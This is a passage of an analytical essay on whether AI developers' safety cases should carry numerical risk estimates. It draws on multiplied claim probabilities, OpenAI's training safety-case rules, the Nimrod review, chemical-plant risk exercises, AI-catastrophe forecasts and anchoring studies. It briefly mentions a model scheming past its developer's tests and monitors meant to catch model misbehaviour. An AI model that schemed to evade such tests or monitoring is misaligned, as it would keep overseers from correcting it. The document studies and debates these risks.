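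Safety engineers also define risk as a combination of probability and severity, so an argument entirely in words still contains a judgement about probability. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a release had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity, and therefore the risk, would seem to be infinite. They suggest the British rule that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the person responsible stop reducing a risk once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. That helps with ordinary hazards, but it doesn't really avoid the problem of infinite severity, because no effort is disproportionate to an infinite harm. Someone still has to judge how much risk each extra safeguard removes, and whether that reduction justifies the effort.

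### Ten claims at 99 percent

A company could also attach probabilities to the claims inside its safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applying a method called Assurance 2.0 to a small piece of the same cyberattack template. The method's developers, Bloomfield and Rushby, require analysts to check an argument's logic before putting any probability on it. Analysts then judge how likely each basic claim is to be true and combine the results.

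In one part of a safety case, a company promises that it can detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Monitoring has to detect the attack within one day, staff have to revise the safety case within the next five, and the company has to switch the model off within one more. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave these three claims probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 percent, and also gave probabilities to four statements that justify the steps of the argument. Multiplying all seven gave an overall confidence of about 20 percent. To reach 95 percent, each probability would have to be about 99.3 percent, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Barrett and colleagues think that would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of the seven, and a full safety case is much longer.

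The same thing happens with any chain of claims that all have to be true. If ten independent claims each have a 99 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904,

or about 90 percent. With a hundred such claims, it is 37 percent.

Whether the claims are independent matters less here than one might expect. Barrett and colleagues also use a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each claim. They list independence among its assumptions, but the method doesn't need it. If each of ten claims has a 1 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can't exceed 10 percent, however the claims are related. Confidence that all ten are true is therefore at least 90 percent. It is at most 99 percent, and reaches that only if the claims are either all true or all false.

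A 10 percent doubt about the argument isn't a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, since a model can be harmless even though the case for its safety contains a mistake. The two are related by

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed).

Suppose that a sound argument would rule out a catastrophe, and that a flawed one would leave a 2 percent chance. If the company is 90 percent confident that its argument is sound, the risk is 0.1 × 0.02, or one in 500. To put the risk at one in a million, the company would need separate evidence that the chance of catastrophe is no more than one in 100,000 even if the argument is flawed. The conference speaker who worried about the Large Hadron Collider was making the same calculation. Doubt about the argument limits how low a risk a safety case can support, whether the company states that risk as a number or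 as "very low."

The arithmetic also partly supports the crowding-out objection. Barrett and colleagues note that adding any uncertain claim lowers the total confidence, so a more thorough safety case tends to get a worse score. A company that lists ten claims at 99 percent each reports 90 percent confidence. If it merged them into three broader claims and still gave each 99 percent, it would report 97 percent for a vaguer argument. The broader claims should have lower probabilities, because each contains several ways to be wrong. But people may not lower them enough, and a company under pressure has no reason to try. Bloomfield and Rushby would let analysts raise the score of a careful case by hand. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make results harder to reproduce.

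Confidence is higher when claims support each other. If two independent lines of argument each have a 90 percent chance of establishing the same conclusion, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99 percent. This gain depends heavily on independence. If half of each line's failures came from a shared cause, such as a flawed test that both relied on, the chance would be only about 95 percent.

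### An estimate inside the argument

Barrett and colleagues conclude that trustworthy probabilities are hard to obtain, but they still recommend assessing confidence in this way because the process improves the safety case. The pathogen example shows how. Suppose that doubts about the safeguards and doubts about the monitoring could each at most double the estimate of 0.01 attacks a year, bringing it to the limit of 0.02. If live video raised the novices' success in the laboratory from 1 to 10 percent, the estimate would rise to 0.1, five times the limit. The company should therefore repeat the laboratory trial first. A real safety case might list dozens of gaps, and a reader who didn't know how much each could change the estimate could easily work on the wrong one.

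This is the best reply to the objection, because here people use the numbers to find the weakest part of the reasoning and re-examine it. Barrett and colleagues propose a similar way to rank doubts about a safety case, based on how likely each doubt is to be justified, how much it would damage the logic, how far it would lower confidence in the top claim, and how much work it would take to resolve.

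Barrett and colleagues' own trial of one of these inputs is less encouraging. They had a panel of language models, acting as experts, estimate how likely eight doubts about the cyberattack template were to prove justified. The panel gave 19 percent to the doubt that a model might scheme its way past the developer's tests. The other seven all fell between 62 and 73 percent, too close together to rank them meaningfully. Ten repeated runs gave similar answers, which shows that the panel was consistent but not that it was accurate. If the eight doubts were independent, the chance that all of them would prove unfounded would be about one in 3,700 on these estimates. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of the doubts.

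It also matters whether the number is part of the safety claim or a measure of confidence in it. A company might write "this system poses no cyber risk" and then report how confident it is in the argument for that claim. Or it might claim that the probability of cyber damage above a certain sum is no more than 1 percent, and build the whole argument to justify that figure. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the second approach if the aim is a well-supported probability. In principle, an official then can't accept the figure without accepting the argument, because the figure is part of the argument's conclusion. Jackson and colleagues' proposal to use risk models as evidence in a safety case is compatible with this approach.

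People who study risk thresholds don't seem to see a conflict between numerical estimates and reasoned safety arguments. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who recommended setting risk thresholds, also wrote *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) with two colleagues. It recommends that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to judge compliance with future regulation. A legislator worried about crowding out could require a safety case and ask for probabilities only where the company has relevant data. The law could also require officials to record their opinion of the safety case before they see the estimate.

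### What OpenAI asks of its own teams

OpenAI has begun to move towards safety cases without any law requiring it. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for what the company's teams should document before they continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

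The guidelines cover how the company trains a model to behave, confines it and monitors it. According to Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone other than the safety case's writer must look for holes in the argument and independently assess the risk in a dissent report. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The company must be ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case.

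Bu mentions no requirement to state a probability of catastrophe, either in the safety case or in the dissent report. But some of the requirements can be measured. OpenAI wants monitoring with high recall, meaning it catches a large share of the known kinds of misbehaviour. A team could test that and report a percentage, the sort of figure Collman and colleagues want companies to publish.

These rules partly protect against crowding out, because the dissenter's job is to attack the reasoning, and a low number wouldn't be an adequate reply. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the safety case, which would help if they were independent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

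### Arguments in words can be empty too

The crowding-out objection depends on there being good reasoning for numbers to displace. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all fourteen people aboard died. Its makers and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. The Nimrod Review, an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people who worked on the safety case had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

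Feakins and colleagues cite the review for the idea of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what everyone already believes. They worry that AI safety cases could become the same kind of exercise. Anthropic's argument about sabotage relies partly on experience with earlier models, which is roughly similar to the assumption that misled the Nimrod's engineers. A new model can differ from its predecessor much more than one flight of an old aircraft differs from the last.

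A safety case can crowd out careful thought just as a number can. In a 2025 paper, Bowen and colleagues took the British military standard to mean that developers can stop testing once they have confirmed one compelling safety case. Feakins and colleagues think this misreads the standard, because the Ministry of Defence expects safety work to continue until equipment goes out of service. Even so, a company in a hurry could read the standard the way Bowen and colleagues did.

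Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, argued in a 2025 post that transparency rules should focus on risk reports and not safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make it harder for people to find out the truth, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, gathered throughout development, so his criticism applies to safety cases as used in AI and not to the method itself.

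That reply seems too quick, because even a proper safety case argues for a conclusion that its author wants to reach. Barrett and colleagues, who favour safety cases, accept that writing one is motivated reasoning. A developer might, for instance, choose a test that its model is likely to fail, then cite the failure as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A report on the size of the risk at least has no conclusion fixed in advance, although a company that wants a low figure can reason its way to one too.

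Barrett and colleagues would deal with the bias by assigning other people to find flaws, first inside the company and then outside it, much as a court hears both a defence lawyer and a prosecutor. They mention an outside review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of accidental launch. One of the people involved thought the review succeeded partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. The same remedy would work for a risk estimate. Having someone with time, expertise and a reason to find mistakes read the filing probably matters more than whether it contains words or numbers.

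### How to measure crowding out

Neither Feakins and colleagues nor Barrett and colleagues measured whether a required number makes people read or write arguments less carefully. SaferAI used a method closer to the right one when it gave a reviewer falsified probabilities to see whether he would notice them, but it did not test whether numbers distracted him from false reasoning.

Researchers could test this objection by giving reviewers safety cases that contain deliberate flaws, such as a trial that tested the wrong version of a model. One group would get only the safety case, a second would also get a risk estimate, and a third would get the estimate and a legal limit just above it. The researchers would compare how many flaws each group found, how long they spent and whether they approved the release. If crowding out works as critics expect, the group with the limit should do worst. A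 fourth group could get the safety case with a verbal rating of "low risk", to check whether any summary has the same effect.

If reviewers found a given flaw 60 percent of the time without a probability estimate and 45 percent of the time with one, the experiment would need about 170 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. There may not be that many qualified reviewers, so each would have to assess several safety cases, some with estimates and some without.

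The effect on companies would be harder to study. Researchers could compare safety cases from before and after a reporting duty took effect, and have outside experts grade the arguments with the dates and estimates removed. They would also want safety cases from companies that the law didn't cover, since arguments might improve or decline everywhere for other reasons. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so one company's change of policy could easily outweigh the effect of the law.

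## How far apart competent estimates fall

An official can usefully compare an estimate of 0.01 attacks a year with a limit of 0.02 only if other competent teams would also have estimated roughly 0.01. If a second team would have estimated 0.1 and a third 0.0005, whether the company meets the limit depends on which team it hired. Critics who complain of false precision suspect that estimates usually vary this much. Researchers can check by giving several teams the same problem and comparing their answers.

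The spread among estimates doesn't measure their error, though. If the true rate is 0.01, five teams whose answers range from 0.001 to 0.1 may have a median that is about right, while five teams that all answer 0.001 are too low by a factor of ten. Averaging more estimates reduces the effect of scatter but doesn't remove a bias that every team shares, which only real outcomes can expose.

### Seven analyses of one ammonia plant

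Chemical engineers have decades of data on how often pipes and tanks fail, and European law requires plants that hold dangerous substances to submit a risk analysis. Between 1988 and 1990, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had eleven teams analyse the same problem. *Case Studies Illustrate the Benefits of Simulation Modeling* (Maggi, Verna and Stevens) reports that their results differed by a factor of up to 100,000. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) explains that the main reason for a second exercise was that the first couldn't trace the causes of these differences in enough detail.

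In the second exercise, which ran from 1998 to 2001, seven teams, including Britain's Health and Safety Executive, analysed an ammonia store (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, 2002). The store had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and the pipes, ship terminal and truck station that served them. The teams had the same documents, visited the site once and could ask the staff questions. Six of them estimated how often each of eleven accidents would happen.

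For the median accident, the highest estimate was about 150 times the lowest. The teams disagreed most about the arm that connects a truck to the plant. One team expected it to break or come loose about once in 270 years, and another about once in 6.7 million years.

Much of this variation arose because the teams interpreted the question differently. When they estimated how often a 10-inch pipe would rupture, some considered 10 metres of pipe and others 900 metres. One team assumed that the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed that it was in continuous use. The organisers therefore specified the lengths, hours and numbers of deliveries, and the teams recalculated their estimates.

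| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, first round | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of a ship's unloading arm | 1,400 | 620 |
| Failure of a truck's unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Across all eleven accidents, the median ratio fell from about 150 to about 44. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as basically one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's arm. This slightly understates the spread, since the ship's arm and the truck's tank also exceed that range. The gap for the truck's tank grew because one team's second figure was more than 600 times its first.

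The remaining differences came mostly from judgement. The teams used different databases of equipment failures, or took different numbers from the same database, and they included different causes of failure. The extreme estimate for the truck's arm came from a team that had split the accident into four causes. Data existed for only one of them, so the analysts guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. Without that team, the ratio would have been 40. Breaking a risk into steps, as SaferAI does, therefore helps only if someone knows something about each step.

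The teams also disagreed about how much harm an accident would do. For the refrigerated tank, some took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the whole tank vanished at once and released everything into the air. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed a hole in 40 percent of the roof. For a ruptured ship's tank, estimates of the distance at which the gas could still kill about 1 percent of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

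### Did the spread change the decision?

The gap between estimates sometimes mattered to planners deciding where people may live. One team calculated that if one of the pressurised tanks burst, the lethal effects would extend 570 metres, while another team calculated 3,800 metres. The choice of estimate could therefore determine whether a housing estate was built on a field or the field was left empty.

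But the teams agreed that the plant as a whole was too dangerous. For accidents with a frequency of once in 100,000 years, their estimates of the number of people affected ran from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch limit at that frequency was 10, so every team that calculated this risk put the plant above the limit. The organisers had made agreement easier by inventing a dense population next to the site. With a more typical population, the estimates might have fallen on both sides of the limit.

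The teams that used probabilities also agreed fairly well about which accidents were more likely. Four of the six ranked the failure of the ship's arm as the most likely, and all six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely or close to it. A regulator might therefore trust a company's claim that one danger is much more likely than another while doubting the probability it gives for each.

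The seventh team rated accidents in words instead of calculating their frequencies, and its ranking was almost the reverse of the others'. It counted how many independent failures each accident would require and based its rating on that count, calling anything that needed more than three "highly improbable". It ranked the accident with the truck's tank among the most probable and the one with the ship's arm among the least. Lauridsen and colleagues blame the method, which ignored how likely each barrier was to fail. They also found that the teams meant different things by "likely event" and "catastrophic event", and warn against using such labels carelessly, even among experts.

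The critics are right that one team's figure can be badly misleading, even for pipes and tanks. Maggi and colleagues, consultants who recommend a different kind of model, report that many engineers and managers now see these analyses as a "necessary evil" for satisfying regulators. But that doesn't make verbal ratings safer, because two companies that both write "low risk" could easily disagree by a factor of 44 without anyone finding out.

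### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

People who assess AI risk lack decades of failure data. The best-known comparison of their estimates is still the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite. It ended in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The tournament's four stages were designed to reward persuasive reasons as well as accuracy. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

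The factor of eight is smaller than the gap for the ammonia plant, but it compares the median forecasts of two large groups, and individuals can be much further apart. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people because they disagreed about AI. The worried ones, all experts, predicted a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, predicted 0.12 percent, which is about 170 times lower. Since these people, unlike the chemical teams, were chosen for their disagreement, 170 probably overstates the gap between two assessors picked at random.

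The gap is perhaps surprisingly small, since engineers differed by more than this about a ship's tank. But the engineers could find out why they differed. Two teams that learn they measured different lengths of pipe can agree on a length, whereas the forecasters had already spent months on each other's arguments and had no similar correction to make. The 22 participants instead looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

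### Does a narrower question bring the answers together?

Estimates of extinction might vary widely only because the question is so large, in which case estimates of a more limited harm should be closer together. Some results from the tournament suggest this. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that superforecasters put the risk of a catastrophe from a natural pathogen at 1 percent and specialists at 0.85 percent. The two groups differed more on the other biological risks, where there is less history to draw on.

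The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) asked a question much closer to what a developer might have to report. Its 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent on the condition that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The forecasters gave similar estimates.

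They also estimated the effect of safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Figures like these could be useful to a legislator choosing between policies, even if they were all three times too high.

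Individual estimates can differ widely around the same median, as a second survey shows. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put almost the same question to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median was again 0.3 percent, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005 percent or less and a quarter said 1 percent or more. The middle half of the estimates therefore spanned a factor of 200, even though the question specified the severity of the harm and the year.

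Narrowing the question seems to reduce disagreement between group averages more than disagreement between individual members. This matters for a reporting requirement because a company would normally file one team's estimate, not the median of 77 people. If it could pick its own experts, it could get 0.005 percent or 1 percent without asking anyone to give an estimate they didn't believe.

SaferAI's experts became less certain of their estimates for cyberattacks as the AI became more capable, even though cyberattacks have a better statistical record and should be the easiest case to estimate. Records of past attacks narrow the estimate of the risk without AI, but a regulator most wants to know how much risk the new model adds.

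Another way to narrow the question is to give people a shared model and let them debate its inputs. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the chance that an individual or a very small group would deliberately start an epidemic. He multiplied the number of people with the necessary training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who wouldn't be stopped, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack would spread. His estimate was 0.15 percent a year, which would rise to 1 percent if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning.

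Six experts and five superforecasters then gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1 percent and 0.6 percent, less than a factor of two below his. The estimates are close, but the eleven were reviewing his report and knew his answer. He also notes that experts using similar models have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism.

### Errors in both directions

None of this shows whose estimate is correct. Nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction, but the tournament included short-range questions, and most participants had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent to the scores that language models reached on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, respectively. The experts did better, at 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent, but they too had considered each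 result less likely than not.

These misses all happened because AI improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one large error than to several separate ones. The same participants overestimated progress on climate technology, so the misses don't reflect a general pessimism about technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

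Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the existing trend. The organisers explain that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A regulator could ask companies to present a simple trend forecast next to their own estimate and explain any difference.

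Participants in the biological study also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Most thought AI wouldn't match the top team of virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, according to the organisers, who tested it with the research group SecureBio.

Assessors have also overestimated the danger from AI. In a 2025 laboratory trial, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks that are important in reconstructing a virus. Half of them could use only the internet, and the others could also use language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results came out, the median respondent in the survey by Parry and colleagues predicted that 12 percent of the first group and 27 percent of the second would succeed. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent.

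Those percentages amount to five people in one group and four in the other, far too few to show that the models were useless, but enough to count against the forecasts. If the true success rate with AI had been 16 percent, as the median superforecaster predicted, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than 1 percent. Virologists did worst, predicting 40 percent. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of what novices could do with current ones.

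People seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would pass tests and overestimated how much an AI that passed them would help a beginner in a laboratory. Estimating catastrophic risk requires judging both. If a company's analysts made both mistakes, the errors might partly cancel, but nobody could count on that, and correcting only one could make the overall estimate worse. Experts were better at predicting AI's progress on tests and superforecasters were better at predicting the trial, so there is no simple rule about whom to trust.

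The two biological surveys are also hard to reconcile. Experts in the first said the yearly risk would be 1.5 percent if AI matched the top virologists, which it then did. The second survey came after that and used a slightly broader definition of the harm, yet its median was only 0.3 percent. The panels weren't the same, and some respondents may not have known about o3's result. Others may have decided that the test meant less than it had seemed to. A regulator who had written "this test score means a 1.5 percent risk" into a rule would have been using a conversion that the next panel of specialists apparently didn't accept. SaferAI's method depends on similar conversions from benchmark scores to changes in risk.

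### What a range from 0.01 to 5 percent would decide

The usual reply to complaints about false precision is that companies should report a range. Suppose a developer estimates that its model has a 0.01 to 5 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people. The top of that range is 500 times the bottom, so reporting it may look like little more than an admission that the developer doesn't know.

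Yet the range would settle some decisions. If parliament had set the limit at one in a million a year, every value in the range would exceed it, and the regulator could refuse permission without knowing which was right. Some safeguards would also be worth buying at any point in the range. Expected deaths run from 100 to 50,000 a year, so a measure that halved the risk for $100 million a year would prevent between 50 and 25,000 deaths a year, at a cost of between $2 million and $4,000 each. Rich countries routinely spend that much per death prevented on road safety or medicine.

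If the measure cost $10 billion a year, perhaps because it delayed a profitable product, each death prevented would cost between $400,000 and $200 million. The first figure is a bargain and the second is hard to justify, so the range doesn't settle whether the measure is worthwhile. It also can't show whether the company's risk is below a limit of 1 percent, which falls inside the range, or whether it is lower than that of a rival whose range is 0.02 to 8 percent. Nor could it show whether the company's risk had doubled since the previous year.

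A regulator would also need to know how likely the different parts of the range are. If every order of magnitude between the two ends is equally likely, the average probability is

(0.05 − 0.0001) / ln(0.05/0.0001) ≈ 0.008,

or 0.8 percent. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is only 0.22 percent, and values above that midpoint account for about 96 percent of the average. Someone who summarised the range by its midpoint would therefore understate the expected harm by a factor of more than three. Evidence that ruled out everything above 1 percent would change the picture far more than evidence that ruled out everything below 0.1 percent.

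Companies don't always need to report both ends of a range. Murray and colleagues suggest claiming, for example, 90 percent confidence that a model with a certain test score will cause expected damage above $1 billion a year. A one-sided claim like that is enough for some decisions, and analysts don't have to defend the end that doesn't matter to the decision.

The more serious difficulty is that ranges tend to be too narrow. Lauridsen and colleagues recall an early European exercise on the reliability of technical systems in which the teams' error ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between their answers. The biological estimates show a similar pattern. Righetti's 90 percent range for the risk without further help from AI was 0.02 to 1.4 percent, a factor of 70. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the best guesses of the middle half of the panel spanned a factor of 200,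 though the survey's question differed somewhat because it also covered accidents and larger groups.

So a range can be falsely precise too. The reply to the critics works only if the range reflects the real uncertainty, and a company can't ensure that just by trying to be modest. Someone has to compare the range with the estimates other people would have given and with what happens.

### Several teams, one model

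The most direct test would copy the ammonia exercise. A regulator would choose one frontier model and one harm, such as more than $1 billion of cyber damage in the following year, and give the same file of test results to six or more teams. No team would see another's work or the developer's estimate before submitting its answer. Without that rule, close agreement like that between the reviewers and Righetti would be hard to interpret.

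The teams would then answer a second time, using shared definitions and assumptions. This second round is probably the most valuable part of the design. At the ammonia plant, it separated disagreement about the question from disagreement about the risk. If most of the spread disappeared, legislators could reduce it by writing better definitions into the law. If it didn't, they would know that the spread came from the evidence or the analysts' judgement.

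It would help if some teams estimated the risk twice, using different methods. In the first European exercise, the consultancy Technica planned to run its software once quickly with the default settings and once in detail, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. One team could likewise break the risk into steps and then make a direct overall judgement, as SaferAI hopes to do. Another group could give only verbal ratings, and explain what it meant by them, to test whether these vary less than numbers.

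Agreement among the teams wouldn't be enough, since they might all share the same bias. The regulator should therefore include inputs that it can check within a year, such as the success rate in a planned laboratory trial or the number of reported ransomware attacks. If a team gave 90 percent ranges for 20 such inputs, about two of the true values should fall outside them. If eight did, the regulator would have good reason to widen that team's other ranges. The regulator could also detect a shared bias, at least on these inputs, by checking whether most teams had erred in the same direction.

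None of this is very expensive. At SaferAI's price for one scenario, six teams would cost about $60,000. Developers might object to sharing details of their models, but the owners of the ammonia plant had the same worry, so the organisers kept the plant's name secret and changed its surroundings and weather.

*Dark Speculation* describes a partial precedent for making an entire industry assess the same hypothetical disaster. An American government programme had insurers estimate their losses from a scripted attack in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The script gives the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. This detail leaves much less room for the kind of misunderstanding that had one chemical team imagining a vanished tank and another a damaged roof. Each insurer reports the losses to its own customers, but none has to estimate how likely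 the attack is, which is the hardest part. *Dark Speculation* proposes something similar for AI, with one group writing the scenarios and an independent group of insurance underwriters estimating their probability and cost.

Regulators could also test how much their own reviews differ. In *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007), officials from several Central and Eastern European countries separately reviewed one operator's risk analysis, as inspectors would. Under a reporting duty for AI, officials would mostly review companies' estimates rather than make their own. If three of six officials would approve the same filing, approval would depend more on which official reviewed it than on the limit in the law.

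A blind exercise would be least informative about loss of control, where few inputs can be checked and the teams might agree only because they had read the same papers. For cyberattacks, and perhaps for biological weapons, it could show whether teams can reliably tell a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.02. If independent teams still differed by a factor of 44 after agreeing on their definitions, as they typically did at the ammonia plant, a company whose true risk was well above a limit of 0.02 could often find a competent team that put it below. A hard limit would then be indefensible, but a duty to report the estimates and their spread could still be defended.

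## What numbers do to the people who read them

A duty to report estimates, even without a hard limit, is useful only if officials can read an estimate without giving it too much weight. Critics doubt that they can. They expect anchoring, in which a number people have already seen pulls their later judgements toward it. They also expect officials to mistake a figure such as "0.4 percent" for a measurement when it is partly a guess. Psychologists have studied both effects, mostly in people with no connection to AI, and the evidence for anchoring is much stronger than the evidence that numbers make readers overconfident.

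### A wheel of fortune and a pair of dice

Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes the best-known demonstration of anchoring. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their best estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. That 20-point difference is about 36 percent of the 55-point difference between the two irrelevant numbers.

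Few people care much about getting that question right. Judges have training, guidelines and a defendant in front of them, so they might do better. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews experiments that Englich ran with Mussweiler and Strack to test this. In one, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that the number was random. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or about right, and chose a sentence. Those who saw the nine-month demand chose longer sentences.

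Some of them might not have believed that the number was random, so in another experiment the participants produced it themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give a three or a nine. Although 79 percent of the participants called the result irrelevant to their decision, the average sentence was about 7.8 months after a nine and 5.3 months after a three, according to *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), the original report of the experiments. The participants were junior lawyers, though popular accounts often describe them as judges. Experience doesn't seem to reduce the bias much. In related studies, experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and felt more certain of their answers.

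Anchoring has held up well in later research. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results and finds an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who has seen a high number gives a larger answer than about 80 percent of the people who have seen a low one. The effect remains large after a correction for extensive publication bias, journals' tendency to print positive results. It shrinks or disappears when people see a number but don't compare it with anything. The size of the effect varies a lot between studies. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviews 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for things, and notes that the later studies found weaker and less consistent anchoring than the early ones.

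### Where a developer's estimate differs from a die

An official who reviews a filing compares the company's number with something, so anchoring is likely. Researchers have found anchoring in doctors' judgements of how likely a patient is to have a given condition, a task closer to a regulator's than choosing a prison sentence is. One leading explanation is that people who check whether a number is right, as the official must, begin by thinking of reasons why it might be, and those reasons then come to mind most easily.

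But a developer's estimate, unlike the roll of a die, deserves some weight. The company knows things about its model that nobody else does, so a sensible official who expected a risk of 1 percent and then read the company's estimate of 0.1 percent would move some way towards the lower figure. The dice experiment shows that people use numbers they should ignore, but it can't show how far they would overuse a number that deserves some weight.

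It also can't show what being pulled "halfway" would mean for very small probabilities. Suppose an official would have said 1 percent without help, and the company files 0.01 percent. On an ordinary scale, halfway between them is about 0.5 percent. In factors of ten, it is

√(1 × 0.01) = 0.1 percent.

If the legal limit were 0.2 percent, the official would reject the model in the first case and approve it in the second. Three months and nine months differ by only a factor of three, so the two scales produce similar results for a prison sentence.

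The courtroom research also suggests that whoever speaks first can influence those who follow, and under a reporting duty that would be the developer. German prosecutors make their sentencing demand before the defence does, and Englich and her colleagues found that defence lawyers moved their own recommendations towards it, apparently without noticing.

Legal limits can also become anchors. When researchers told mock jurors that damages couldn't exceed some maximum, the jurors sometimes awarded more than they would have without a limit. A statutory limit of 0.02 catastrophic attacks a year might similarly draw companies' and officials' estimates towards 0.02. This would be most harmful where an official would otherwise have estimated 0.1.

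### Officials who saw numbers and officials who saw words

Anchoring moves an estimate up or down. The complaint about false precision is that a number makes shaky evidence look solid, so people who read it act too boldly. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) on 407 officials attending two advanced military education programmes, mostly American officers at about the rank of colonel, and on 3,017 people recruited online.

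The officials read about proposed operations, such as a special forces raid to free three hostages. Half read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, and half read that there was a 65 percent chance they were there. Each group read about the raid's other risks in the same format, either words or percentages. The officials rated their support for the raid from 1 to 7, and their support for waiting for more information.

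Officials who saw percentages were no readier to act than those who saw words, though they should have been if numbers create an illusion of rigour. Among 208 officials who each considered three operations, numbers made no significant difference to overall support for the operations (a drop of 0.10 points). Among 199 others who considered only one version of the hostage raid, average support for the raid fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Support for the operations also fell among the people recruited online, by 0.45 points on average. Numbers didn't consistently raise support in any version of the three operations.

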